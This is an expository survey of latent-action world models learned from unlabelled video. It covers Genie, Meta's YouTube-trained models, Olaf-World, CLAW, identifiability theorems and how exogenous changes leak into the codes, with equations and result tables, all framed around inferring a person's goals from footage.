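Google has since released much more capable versions. It previewed Genie 3 in August 2025 and opened it to some paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Genie 4, which generates sound as well as video, followed in October 2026 as a research preview for selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

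Bruce and colleagues explain in detail where the first Genie's actions come from, but Google's public descriptions of the later models concentrate on what a user can do. Google DeepMind's official page, *Genie 4*, presents the model as a way to make photorealistic worlds from text and images and interact with them in real time. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that Genie simulates things like spilled water and rolling balls without a game engine. *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with two members of the team, says that Genie learns how a world changes when someone presses a button such as left, right or forward.

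A model could fit all of these descriptions whether its developers inferred the actions from video, recorded real key presses, or combined the two. An impressive demonstration of Genie 4 is therefore not evidence that latent actions work, and the published results on Genie's codes apply only to the 2024 model.

### Limiting codes for ordinary video

Platform games are an easy case because one character does most of the moving and the player has only a few buttons. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained their model on YoutubeTemporal-1B, a large collection of ordinary YouTube videos in which people dance, cook, play instruments and walk in and out of the frame. A fixed, pretrained video encoder called V-JEPA 2 turns each frame into a set of features, and the forward model predicts the next frame's features rather than its pixels.

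Garrido and colleagues compared three kinds of bottleneck on this footage.

The first is noise. The inverse model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each of the code's 128 numbers, and the forward model receives a random draw from that distribution. Training adds a penalty for every number,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big),$$

which is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. In that case the number is pure noise and carries no information. To send a precise value, the inverse model has to shrink $\sigma$, and the penalty rises. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$, for example, the expression without $\beta$ comes to about 1.8. Increasing $\beta$ makes precision more expensive and so tightens the limit.

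The second is sparsity, encouraged by a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the 128 numbers. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero, so each change has to be described with only a few. On its own, it would also reward shrinking the whole code, so further terms keep the codes large and varied enough to be useful.

The third is vector quantisation, with codebooks of between 16 and 32,768 entries.

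Noise and sparsity could both be adjusted over a wide range, from codes that carry almost no information to codes that allow nearly the best possible prediction. Quantisation could not be adjusted this way, and even with the larger codebooks its predictions stayed close to those of a model with no latent action. When a man walks into a room, the models with noisy or sparse codes reproduce him walking in, although not the exact colour of his shirt, while the quantised model produces a moving blob. Eight codes may be enough for a platform game, but a fixed list seems badly suited to the variety of things people do in YouTube videos.

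The training videos also limit what a model can represent. Garrido and colleagues trained another version on robot recordings alone and gave it footage of a person entering a room. The model generated a robot arm coming into view, because an arm was the only thing that moved in its training videos.

### Codes for places in the camera's view

People, dogs and cars have no controls in common, so a code can't stand for the same muscle or button in every video. All the videos are filmed by a camera, however, and Garrido and colleagues found that their codes describe movement at a particular place in the picture. They inferred codes from a video of a man walking and applied them to a video of two people standing still. Only the person closest to where the man had been in the picture began to walk.

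The codes also transfer between very different objects. When the team applied the codes from a video of a man moving left to a video of a ball in flight, the ball stopped and then moved left. They then inferred new codes from this altered video and applied them to the original footage of the man, who moved left again.

In another test, codes taken from a video of two people each raising their right arm were applied to a video of one person, who then raised both arms. The codes seem to have meant roughly "an arm goes up here and another goes up there", without specifying how many people were involved.

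This flexibility is useful for a world model, but it makes goals harder to infer. The code for moving left is the same whether a ball or a man moves, although a ball can't choose to move. The code's meaning also depends on the camera's position. If two cameras film the same walk from opposite sides of a street, one records movement to the left and the other movement to the right, although the person made only one choice.

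Garrido and colleagues measured transfer more systematically with the same round trip. They inferred codes from one video, applied them to another, then inferred codes from the result and applied those to the first video. On videos of human activity, this raised the prediction error by 30% for the loosest sparse codes, 34% for the loosest noisy codes and only 3% for the tightest quantised codes. The 3% figure is weak evidence that the quantised codes transfer well, because codes that hardly affect the prediction would add little error even if they transferred badly.

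### Steering the model with known actions

A robot can use this world model only if its commands can be turned into latent actions. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network, called a controller, to do this. It takes a known command and the features of the previous frame, and outputs the latent action that the inverse model would have inferred. It needs the frame because the right latent action depends on the camera. Without the frame, the controller learned to output a latent action that produced no movement.

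They then used the model to plan. For a robot arm, the planner draws 300 random sequences of three commands and uses the world model to predict where each would lead. It keeps the ten that end closest to an image of the goal, draws new sequences around those, and repeats this 15 times. The test compares the total movement in the resulting plan with the movement that led to the goal in the original recording. A second test, on recordings from a moving camera, uses a similar method to plan a route. They trained the world model only on YouTube videos and used the robot and navigation data to train the controllers.

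| Model | Arm: error in metres | Navigation: relative pose error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, tight limit | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Noise, medium limit | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Noise, loose limit | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sparsity, tight limit | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Sparsity, medium limit | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Sparsity, loose limit | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Quantisation, tight limit | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Quantisation, loose limit | 0.14 | 0.42 |
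| V-JEPA 2-AC, trained with true actions | 0.15 | – |
| Best V-JEPA 2 world model, trained with true actions | 0.05 | – |
| NoMaD, a policy trained with true actions | – | 0.52 |
| NWM, a world model trained with true actions | – | 0.35 |

The best latent-action model beat one of the two baselines in each test and lost to the other. Much of the remaining gap on the arm task comes from the training videos rather than the missing labels. When Garrido and colleagues trained a latent-action model on the robot recordings without the commands, its error fell to 0.06 metres, almost the same as that of the best model that had the commands.

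Quantised codes do fine here because moving an arm to a position is simple compared with the range of things people do on YouTube. Success at planning therefore doesn't show that a set of codes can represent ordinary human behaviour. The quality of the predicted video was also an unreliable guide to how well the codes would work for planning. The loosest noisy codes gave the best plans in both tests, although the medium ones gave slightly better predictions when steered by the controller.

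### Keeping the meaning of a code across scenes

The odd and even squares in the sprite game are an example of a general problem. *Olaf-World* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual prediction loss never forces a code to mean the same thing in different scenes.

Suppose an encoder $E$ infers codes and a decoder $D$ predicts the next frame from them. For each scene $c$, choose any reversible relabelling $G_c$ of the codes. Now build a new pair that applies the relabelling and then undoes it:

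$$E'(x_t,x_{t+1})=G_c\big(E(x_t,x_{t+1})\big),\qquad D'(x_t,z)=D\big(x_t,G_c^{-1}(z)\big).$$

The two changes cancel, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. But a code taken from scene $A$ and used in scene $B$ now passes through $G_B^{-1}G_A$, so one that meant "forward" in $A$ can mean something else in $B$. A standard noise penalty removes most of this freedom, but the model can still swap two of the code's numbers or reverse their signs from one scene to the next.

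The proof shows that meanings can drift, but not how much they do in practice. Networks often learn consistent meanings even when training doesn't require it, as Genie's did within CoinRun. To measure the drift, Jiang and colleagues used computer-generated videos with eight recorded actions, which were moving and turning the camera, each in four directions. Some videos show the world through the character's eyes, and others show the character from behind. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the actions from the codes in one kind of video, then tested it on the other.

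Their remedy is to give all scenes a common reference. A fixed video encoder, again V-JEPA 2, turns each frame $i$ of a clip into a list of features $s_i$. The average change over $K$ steps is

$$\tau=\frac1K\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(s_{i+1}-s_i)=\frac{s_K-s_0}{K}.$$

The intermediate frames cancel, so this is the difference between the features of the last frame and those of the first. A small network then maps the average of the clip's latent actions into the same feature space, and an extra loss trains the network's output to point in the same direction as $\tau$. If walking forward changes the features in a similar way in a forest and in a city, the loss pushes the latent actions for walking forward in the two settings closer together.

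The table compares Olaf-World with AdaWorld, an earlier model that limits its codes with noise but has no common reference. The score is macro-F1, which combines the share of an action's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right, averaged over the eight actions. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
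| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Olaf-World's codes are clearly better, but they still get much worse when the viewpoint changes. The remaining confusion is mostly between looking left and looking right. Jiang and colleagues expected this, because turning the camera moves the image differently in first-person and third-person views. Their method aligns codes by visible effect, so it can't match the codes for the same control when its effects differ.

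The improvement also depends on the encoder. In a shorter training run, an encoder trained on still images helped far less than either of two encoders trained on video. The common reference therefore depends on which changes the chosen encoder represents as similar.

Better-aligned codes are easier to connect to real controls. With one minute of labelled first-person video, Olaf-World's error in following commands to rotate the camera was 0.47, compared with 0.64 for AdaWorld and 1.28 for a model trained directly on the true actions, without latent-action training. With two hours of labels, the errors were much closer, at 0.38, 0.38 and 0.45. On unfamiliar images such as anime scenes and oil paintings, Olaf-World and the directly trained model also had almost the same error.

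### Continuous codes without a fixed limit

The models described so far all limit how much information a latent action can contain. CLAW represents each latent action as 32 continuous numbers with no such explicit limit, and trains the inverse model to leave out information about the particular scene.

During training, the world model in CLAW predicts the future twice, once from the current frame and the latent action, and once from the latent action alone. If the second prediction is good, the latent action must contain part of the future picture. Ayalew and colleagues therefore reverse the gradient that flows from this prediction into the inverse model. The world model learns to predict the future from the latent action alone, while the inverse model learns to prevent it. The first prediction still trains the inverse model to encode the change, because the world model needs that information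 to predict the future from the current frame.

The reversed gradient starts at zero strength and grows during training, reaching 46% of full strength a tenth of the way through. If it were strong from the beginning, the inverse model might learn to send no information, and the world model would learn to predict without it.

Without the penalty, success at planning in Crafter fell from 68% to 27%, because the predictions hardly depended on the codes. In an imitation test in the same game, an agent using CLAW's codes collected an average of 4.5 pieces of wood, compared with 3.0 for the next-best method and 1.1 for LAPO. Results in simulated robotics were more mixed. CLAW came first in four of six planning tasks, but pressed a blue button in only 12% of attempts, compared with 29% for AdaWorld.

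CLAW's treatment of uncertainty also suits reward inference, which depends on the probabilities of different outcomes. Its world model is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and can generate a different plausible frame each time. In Crafter, moving up reveals a new strip of land at the top of the screen. Ten CLAW samples with the same code all showed the same movement but different land in the new strip, while LAPO produced the same frame every time.

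As in the sprite game, the codes do not capture commands that have no visible effect. Ayalew and colleagues examined about 34,000 steps of Crafter play. In 22% of the steps with almost no visible change, the player had given a command other than "do nothing", usually a move into an obstacle. Someone who studied only the codes would miss these failed attempts to move, which may be better evidence of a goal than many successful moves.

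### Asking what would have happened otherwise

We can infer something about the woman's goals from her choice of the stairs only if we know what would have happened if she had taken the lift. An observer could use a latent-action world model to find out, by starting from the frame that shows her in the lobby, replacing the code inferred from her real movement with a different one, and generating the frames that follow. The model bases these frames on what it has learned from videos of other people in lobbies, including those who took the lift.

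The options in this simulation are the model's own codes. Genie has only eight, so one can try them all. Continuous codes are unlimited in number, and most arbitrary lists of 32 or 128 numbers don't correspond to anything. Garrido and colleagues tried to draw random codes that resemble real ones. This worked for tightly constrained codes but failed for loosely constrained ones, which capture human movement best. CLAW's planner avoids the problem by replacing every candidate with the nearest code in a reference set inferred from real transitions. Its options are therefore things someone did in the recordings, though they may not be possible in the current scene.

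The world model may show an impossible option as possible. Ayalew and colleagues gave CLAW the code for moving up when the square above the character was water, which blocks movement in Crafter. CLAW turned the water into sand and moved the character onto it. Olaf-World similarly sometimes removes or alters an obstacle when a transferred movement would lead to a collision. In the lobby, a model of this kind might open the doors of a broken lift, and the observer would conclude that the woman had turned down a ride that was never available.

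A latent action also covers only a fraction of a second, whereas taking the lift involves thousands of small movements. Even Genie's eight codes allow about 280 trillion different sequences over 16 frames, and almost none of them are anything a person would call an option. A latent action policy could fill in the later steps by predicting what people usually do next. The observer would then compare what the woman did with what would have happened if she had started differently and continued like a typical person in the videos. But she may not be typical, and her own habits from that point on are part of what the observer is trying to explain.

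## What it means for a latent action to match a true one

We can learn something about the woman in the lobby from a simulated alternative only if its code stands for something she could have chosen. The codes' names don't matter, since nothing in a video determines them, but other differences between the codes and her actions can matter a great deal.

### Five ways to differ

In a version of the three-move sprite game that also has a lamp flickering on its own, the inferred actions can differ from the true ones in five ways.

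| Difference | Example | Effect on predicting the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Codes 1, 2 and 3 stand for right, left and stay | None |
| Merged | One code stands for both left and stay | More error, unless the merged actions have the same effect |
| Split | Two codes both stand for right | None |
| Dependent on the situation | Code 1 means right on odd squares and left on even ones | None, if the forward model can see the square |
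| Includes changes nobody chose | One code means "right, lamp on" and another "right, lamp off" | Less error |

The prediction loss penalises only the merging of actions with different effects. It does not penalise renaming actions, splitting them, or making their codes depend on the situation, and it is lower for codes that record the lamp. Of these five mismatches, only renaming is also always harmless for inferring goals.

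The differences can also occur together. The duplicate codes in BigFish, for example, are probably both split and dependent on the situation.

### Three requirements

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives a precise definition of a match. The demonstrator sees a frame $o$ and picks an action $a$ from a finite list with probability $\pi(a\mid o)$. The next frame is then $o'=g(o,a)$, so the demonstrator may act at random but each action has exactly one outcome in each situation. The inverse model gives each code $z$ a probability $q(z\mid o,o')$. Substituting the real outcome gives the probability that action $a$, taken in situation $o$, receives code $z$:

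$$v(z\mid o,a)=q\big(z\mid o,g(o,a)\big).$$

Lachapelle requires three things of this function:

- *Determinism.* The same action in the same situation always receives the same code, so we can write $z=v(o,a)$.
- *Disentanglement.* The code doesn't depend on the situation, so $v(o,a)=v(a)$.
- *Informativeness.* Different actions receive different codes, so $a_1\neq a_2$ implies $v(a_1)\neq v(a_2)$.

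Lachapelle illustrates the second requirement with a task that has two actions, left and right. In situation $o_0$, left receives code 1 and right receives code 2. In situation $o_1$, the codes are swapped. Determinism holds, and the codes separate the two actions within each situation, but code 1 stands for a different action in each. If a demonstrator alternates between the two situations and always goes left, the codes are 1, 2, 1, 2. Someone who saw only the codes might conclude that the demonstrator kept changing direction.

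When all three requirements hold, each true action has exactly one code of its own. A single lookup table then translates codes into actions in every situation, and a small set of labelled examples is enough to learn it. If disentanglement fails, the translator also has to learn how the table changes from one situation to another.

### When training guarantees a match

Lachapelle proves that a version of LAPO's training meets the requirements under four assumptions. This version adds a penalty on the inverse model's uncertainty to the usual prediction error:

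$$\min_{\hat g,\,q}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_z q(z\mid o,o')\,\lVert o'-\hat g(o,z)\rVert^2+\beta\,H\big(q(\cdot\mid o,o')\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat g$ is the learned forward model, $H$ is the entropy and $\beta$ is a positive weight. There must be at least as many codes as actions, and $\hat g$ and $q$ must both vary continuously with the frames. Write $S_a$ for the *support* of action $a$, which is roughly the set of situations in which the demonstrator sometimes takes it. The assumptions are:

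1. *Continuity.* For every action, $g(o,a)$ is continuous in $o$, so a small change in the situation makes only a small change to the outcome.
2. *Distinct effects.* In every situation, different actions have different outcomes: $a_1\neq a_2$ implies $g(o,a_1)\neq g(o,a_2)$.
3. *Connected use.* Each $S_a$ is connected, meaning that it forms a single piece.
4. *Overlap.* For every pair of actions the demonstrator uses, $S_{a_1}\cap S_{a_2}\neq\varnothing$, so the two supports share at least one situation.

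The first two assumptions imply determinism. They ensure that the pairs $(o,o')$ produced by one action form a closed set disjoint from the set for any other action. A continuous inverse model can therefore identify the action with certainty from every pair, and a forward model can then predict perfectly. Since this solution has zero loss, every optimal solution does too. The entropy term in the loss is then zero, so each transition in the data receives one code with certainty.

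Disentanglement follows from the third assumption. For a fixed action $a$ and code $z$, the probability $v(z\mid o,a)$ varies continuously with the situation $o$, but by the previous step it is always 0 or 1 on $S_a$. A continuous quantity can't jump from 0 to 1 within a connected set, so the probability is constant on $S_a$. The action therefore has the same code wherever the demonstrator uses it.

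To prove informativeness, suppose two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ shared a code. By the fourth assumption, their supports have in common some situation $o_0$. The forward model makes only one prediction from $o_0$ and the shared code, and because the prediction error is zero, that prediction must equal both $g(o_0,a_1)$ and $g(o_0,a_2)$. This contradicts the second assumption.

The argument for disentanglement depends on discrete codes as well as connected situations. If codes were continuous, their meaning could drift from one scene to the next without the jumps that the proof rules out. Lachapelle offers the theorem to explain why discrete codes work well in practice, but it doesn't quite cover the codes people use. LAPO's rounding assigns each transition directly to one code, without probabilities that must vary smoothly, and Lachapelle conjectures that this could allow those jumps.

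The result also describes the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data, which no real training run reaches. It doesn't apply to the sprite game as described, because the game's ten frames are disconnected points. A code can therefore change its meaning from one square to the next, which is why the odd-and-even scheme reaches zero loss.

### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose a player presses jump while the character is already in the air, and the game ignores it. The outcome is the same as if the player had pressed nothing, so the second assumption fails there. "Jump" then gets its own code on the ground but shares the code for "nothing" in the air, which violates disentanglement.

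Continuity may fail too. A tiny difference in height decides whether the character has landed, and so whether the jump button works. A continuous forward model can't reproduce this discontinuity with a single code, so it may learn one code for pressing jump on the ground and another for pressing it in the air.

This counts as a mismatch if the true action is the button press, which the codes have lost, but not if it is the movement, since no jump occurred. Ayalew and colleagues also found the opposite discrepancy. In Crafter, some steps on which the player did nothing received codes far from the usual "do nothing" code, because the status display or something else in the scene had changed. They conclude that some of the apparent mixing of actions in plots of latent codes reflects this ambiguity rather than model error.

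The case is easier when two buttons always do the same thing. The second assumption then fails in every state, and the codes always merge the two buttons. This matters only if the player cares which one to press.

Delays cause more trouble. Suppose the woman presses the lift button and the doors open twenty seconds later. If the camera can't see the button light up, the frames around the press look as if she had done nothing, while the frames in which the doors open show a large change even though she is standing still. The inverse model therefore places the informative code when the doors open instead of when she presses the button. Schmidt and Jiang acknowledge this limitation of LAPO, whose policy models the visible effects of actions and so reproduces any delay. They suggest giving the models more frames. Lachapelle's setting allows this, but an "action" is then a whole sequence of choices.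 With three possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences, and the assumptions about distinct effects and overlapping use would have to hold for all of them.

Finally, people never take some actions in certain situations. If nobody in the videos swims and types in the same place, one code can mean "swimming stroke" at the pool and "key press" at the desk, and every prediction will still be correct. A single action can also get more than one code if there are gaps between the situations where people take it. If the videos show people climbing stairs in two buildings, with no chain of intermediate scenes to connect them, climbing can have one code in the first building and another in the second. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so a trained network may still find consistent codes. But the theorem gives little reason to expect consistent codes for ordinary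 video, because its scenes vary so much.

### When outcomes are random

The theorem also assumes that each action has a single outcome. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses the example of a television to show why this assumption matters. In a video, the television's channel changes from time to time. Either someone off camera is using a remote control or the television is faulty, and we can't tell which from the footage.

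The difficulty remains even if we know that there are two actions. The video reveals only the mixture

$$P(o'\mid o)=\sum_a p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi(a\mid o).$$

Suppose the next frame shows channel 1 half the time and channel 2 half the time. The viewer might use two actions equally often, with each action selecting its own channel either every time or only three times in four. Both explanations fit any amount of footage exactly, but they imply different degrees of control for the viewer.

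Schur proves that footage from several people can identify the true actions if we know who is acting in each clip, the world responds to everyone in the same way, and their habits differ enough. It does so by selecting the explanation in which the actions' effects are as similar to each other as the data allow. Actions with identical effects still merge into one, whose probability is the sum of theirs.

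The condition on habits is demanding. With two actions, Schur's definition requires that in every situation one person always takes the first action and another always takes the second. Suppose the remote always works, but one viewer presses it 90% of the time and another 10%. The selected explanation then has two imaginary actions, one that changes the channel 90% of the time and one that changes it 10% of the time. The first viewer always takes the former, and the second always takes the latter. This explanation reproduces the footage perfectly but gets both the controls and the habits wrong.

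### What does a person control?

In a video game, the controller defines the true actions. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* points out that "action" has no such clear meaning in natural video, which also mixes what the person holding the camera does with what everyone in view does. Even if the video shows only one person picking up a cup of tea, we can describe what she controls in several ways.

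| Level | What she controls | What the video shows |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles | How hard each muscle pulls | Only the resulting movement |
| Hand | Where her hand goes and how it closes | Most of it, while the hand is in view |
| Object | Where the cup goes | Most of it, while the cup is in view |
| Task | Whether to drink the tea or clear the table | A series of steps over many seconds |

*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) surveys what software can recover from first-person video. Software can estimate the positions of the hand's joints and often the path of the object. Hidden fingers and uncertain depth distort these estimates, and hand positions measured relative to a moving camera mix the hand's motion with the wearer's own. Forces are even harder to estimate because images alone don't fully determine them.

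Lachapelle's assumptions fit movements of the hand and the object best, and fail in different ways for muscle-level and task-level actions. Several patterns of muscle tension can produce the same movement, so muscle-level actions don't have distinct visible effects and the codes merge them. A task such as "drink the tea" is compatible with many different next frames, so an action no longer has a single outcome. The codes must also capture how the person reaches for the cup, which splits one task into many codes.

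A single code can match a hand movement well, yet merge several different muscle patterns and capture only a small part of a task. Whether it matches "the true action" depends on whether we define actions at the level of movements, muscles or tasks.

For inferring goals, the relevant level of description is the one at which she compared her options. In the lobby, she chose between the stairs and the lift, so we probably learn little about what she wanted from the exact path of her foot to the first step. Lower levels still matter when she cares about them. If climbing hurts her knee, the effort belongs in the reward, even though she chose only between routes. Someone with a sore wrist may deliberately choose a looser grip on a cup, which makes the grip an option. A reasonable rule is to use the coarsest description that still distinguishes the options she considered and captures the differences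 she cared about.

A latent action is too brief to represent a choice such as "take the lift", so even codes that matched every hand movement perfectly would still have to be grouped into such choices. The theorem doesn't specify how to group them.

### Measuring a match

Researchers most often test latent actions with a *linear probe*. They freeze the trained model, then fit the best linear formula $\hat a=Mz+b$ to predict the recorded true actions from the codes. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) describes the probe's normalised squared error as a widely used measure of latent-action quality. *ELA* includes this deliberately simple probe alongside its decoding tests because decoding accuracy may partly reflect the quality of the decoder instead of the codes.

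A probe needs recorded actions, and it tests for a match only at the level those recordings describe. *OneLA* (2026) uses probes on robot and other data, and for robots its standard is each dataset's own convention for commands. A code could match those commands well and still merge movements that differ in ways the dataset doesn't record.

*Mutual information* measures how many bits a code reveals about the true action, however complicated the relation between them:

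$$I(Z;A)=\sum_{z,a}p(z,a)\log_2\frac{p(z,a)}{p(z)\,p(a)}.$$

Renaming the codes doesn't change their mutual information with the moves. But this measure doesn't account for the situation, so it can understate or overstate how well the codes match the moves. Suppose the sprite goes left and right equally often on every square, and spends equal time on odd and even squares. Under the odd-and-even scheme, the codes have zero mutual information with the moves, although the code and the square together determine the move. Suppose instead that the player always goes right on the left half of the row and left on the right half, spending equal time in each. A code that only names the half has one bit of mutual information with the move, but it adds nothing to what the current frame shows.

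Codes that contain information beyond the action don't score lower for it on either probes or mutual information. *MVP-LAM* (2026) uses both measures to show that its codes are informative about robot actions, and acknowledges that codes that also record the camera's viewpoint could score just as well.

In a simulator, researchers can test for surplus content directly by changing one thing at a time. In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) used simulated bodies that move in front of natural video. They froze either the body or the background and measured how much the codes changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined response in LAPO, 40% in LAOM (which predicts learned features instead of pixels), and 9% in their own model. When they trained LAOM with an extra target based on optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the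 picture, the linear probe's error fell in all four tasks, from 5.49 to 3.06 in the one with a walking body. But the background's share of the response rose slightly, to 44%, which the probe alone would not have revealed.

The opposite problem is a code that gets credit for what the current situation already reveals. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed a score to correct for this. They train three predictors of the same target, such as the robot's recorded command. One sees only the robot's current state, one sees the state and the latent action, and one sees the state and something that isn't an action, such as how far through the task the robot is. With $E$ for each predictor's error on recordings it wasn't trained on, the score is

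$$\rho=\frac{E_{\text{state + latent action}}}{\min\{E_{\text{state}},\,E_{\text{state + non-action}}\}}.$$

A score below 1 means that the latent action adds something neither alternative provides. On 49 demonstrations by a real robot, five published models averaged between 0.75 and 1.10. Three scored below 1, but UniVLA scored 1.01, and MVP-LAM scored 1.10 despite the favourable probe and mutual-information results in its own paper. UniVLA and MVP-LAM also had the longest codes, with 512 numbers each, which makes overfitting more likely. When Zhou and colleagues reduced every model's codes to eight numbers for a test on five simulated tasks, MVP-LAM scored 0.99 and UniVLA still scored 1.01.

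Zhou and colleagues caution that a code scoring above 1 may still contain information about the action, and that a code with a low score may not be the action itself. For example, a code that copied the whole next frame could score very low, because one of the targets is the change in the robot's physical state.

Testing whether a code works in another scene addresses dependence on the situation. Ayalew and colleagues collect transitions with the same true action, take the code from transition $j$ and use it to predict the outcome in scene $k$. If $M_{jk}$ is the resulting error, they average

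$$D_{jk}=\frac{M_{jk}-M_{jj}}{M_{jk}+M_{jj}+\epsilon}$$

over all pairs of different scenes, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A result near 0 means that codes work as well in other scenes as in their own, and a result near 1 means that they hardly transfer at all. But this measure has the same weakness as the round-trip test on YouTube videos: a code that the forward model ignores averages exactly 0, because $M_{jk}$ then depends only on the scene $k$ and the terms for $jk$ and $kj$ cancel.

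*ShadowDancer* (2026) reports this problem with a similar measure, the error with another scene's code divided by the error with the scene's own. On third-person videos, a baseline model scored close to the ideal ratio of 1, but a linear probe could predict the character's motion from its codes no better than chance. Transfer scores are therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the codes contain information about the action.

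A model can do well on all of these measures and still be wrong about the actions nobody took. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, stresses that predicting observed video doesn't by itself identify what would have happened under other actions, and recommends testing models on substituted actions. Zhou and colleagues came close to this in their simulated tasks, where they restarted the simulator from the same state and took four different actions. A decoder then had to identify the action from the codes. It succeeded 66% of the time with the best model, DiLA, but only 27% with MVP-LAM and 25% with UniVLA. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Nobody can run this test on the woman in the lobby, because she can't be returned to the same moment and made to take the lift.

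## Changes in the video that the demonstrator did not cause

As a woman walks through a lobby towards the stairs, a courier crosses behind her, the lift doors open for somebody else, and the camera shakes. Researchers call changes like these, which the demonstrator did not cause, *exogenous*.

The loss that trains a latent-action model covers the whole frame, so the courier's steps count toward it in the same way as the demonstrator's. A code that records which way the courier turns lowers the prediction error, just as one that records the flickering lamp does in the sprite game. Encoding camera shake is especially useful for lowering the error because shake moves every pixel at once. A bottleneck doesn't solve this because, as Xie and colleagues point out, it limits how much information a code can carry but not which changes the code records.

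### A model simple enough to solve

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the neural networks with matrices, so that they could work out exactly what training produces. A frame is a list of numbers $o$, and the next frame is

$$o'=o+q+\varepsilon,\qquad q=Xa.$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrator's action, the matrix $X$ turns it into a visible change $q$, and $\varepsilon$ is all the exogenous change. The inverse model outputs $z=Co+Do'$, and the forward model predicts $\hat o'=Ao+Bz$. The code $z$ has far fewer numbers than a frame, which is the bottleneck. Training chooses $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ to minimise the average squared error. Substituting the first equation into the other two gives

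$$o'-\hat o'=(I-A-BC-BD)\,o+(I-BD)(q+\varepsilon).$$

Suppose that the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, which stops being true when the demonstrator's choices depend on what she sees. The average squared sizes of the two terms then simply add up. Setting $A=I-B(C+D)$ makes the first term zero, and this choice costs nothing because $A$ appears nowhere else. The remaining loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert (I-BD)(q+\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2 .$$

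The product $BD$ compresses a change into the code and expands it again. With $d_z$ numbers in the code, it can reproduce changes along at most $d_z$ directions, and everything else is lost. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions that minimize this loss. It starts with the direction along which the data vary most, then takes the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first $d_z$ of these directions gives the smallest possible loss, which is the total variance along the rest.

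The loss depends only on the sum $q+\varepsilon$, so it doesn't separate changes the demonstrator caused from changes they didn't. The code keeps whatever varies most. If there is no exogenous change, a code with as many numbers as the action captures the action completely, even though the model was trained without action labels.

### The woman, the courier and the camera

Describe each frame of the lobby by two numbers, the woman's position and the courier's, and let the code be a single number. At each step the woman moves 1 unit left or right with equal probability, and the courier independently moves 2 units left or right. The covariance matrix of the changes is

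$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A code for the woman's movement gives a loss of 4, because it leaves the courier's variance unexplained, while a code for the courier's movement gives a loss of only 1. Any mixture of the two falls in between. Training therefore produces a latent action that contains no information about the woman, and an observer who mistook it for her action would attribute the courier's route to her preferences. If the courier moved only half a unit at a time, with a variance of 0.25, the best code would describe the woman's movement instead.

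Now replace the courier with a potted plant that never moves, and let the camera shift so that everything in the picture moves 1 unit left or right at random. With $a$ for the woman's step and $s$ for the shift, the two numbers change by $a+s$ and $s$, which gives

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction of largest variance is about $(0.85,\,0.53)$, so the code is

$$z=0.85\,(a+s)+0.53\,s=0.85\,a+1.38\,s.$$

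The camera moves no further than the woman, but it accounts for 72% of the code's variance because its movement changes both numbers. In a real frame, camera movement changes nearly every pixel.

A code with two numbers would capture everything in either example. A linear probe could then recover the woman's step perfectly, but the code would also include the changes caused by the courier or the camera.

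Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with frames of 128 numbers and actions of eight. Independent noise in each of the 128 numbers, like the noise from a cheap camera sensor, did almost no harm even when its standard deviation was half that of the controllable change. This noise adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't change how the directions rank. Zhang and colleagues then added a second agent, whose actions also had eight numbers. When the second agent's effects had half the standard deviation of the demonstrator's, the code described the demonstrator first, and eight numbers was still the best code size. When the second agent's effects had twice the standard deviation of the demonstrator's, the code described the second agent first, and no code size excluded it.

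### Why the next background passes through the code

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* splits the world into a part the agent controls, $s$, and an exogenous part, $\xi$, which changes on its own. The next exogenous state, $\xi'$, is visible only in the next frame, and only the inverse model receives that frame. If the forward model predicts anything about $\xi'$ that doesn't follow from the current frame, the information must have come through the inverse model's code.

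In the linear model, training always uses this route. Suppose the best possible code contained nothing about $\xi'$. The forward model's prediction then couldn't vary with $\xi'$, and its error would include the full variance of the next background along every direction that $B$ can produce. Changing only the inverse model to make the code match the next frame along those directions would remove that part of the error. The loss would fall, so the original code could not have been the best. The proof requires the exogenous changes to vary in all directions of the frame, an assumption described in the paper as natural for large collections of ordinary video.

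The paper tested for this leak in LAPA, a latent-action model for robots, using recordings of real robot arms and an altered copy in which a simulated robot of a different make performs the same movements. The inverse model received the original current frame and the altered next frame, and the forward model received the resulting code with the original current frame. The robot in the predicted frame looked like the simulated one. If the code had carried only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after that movement.

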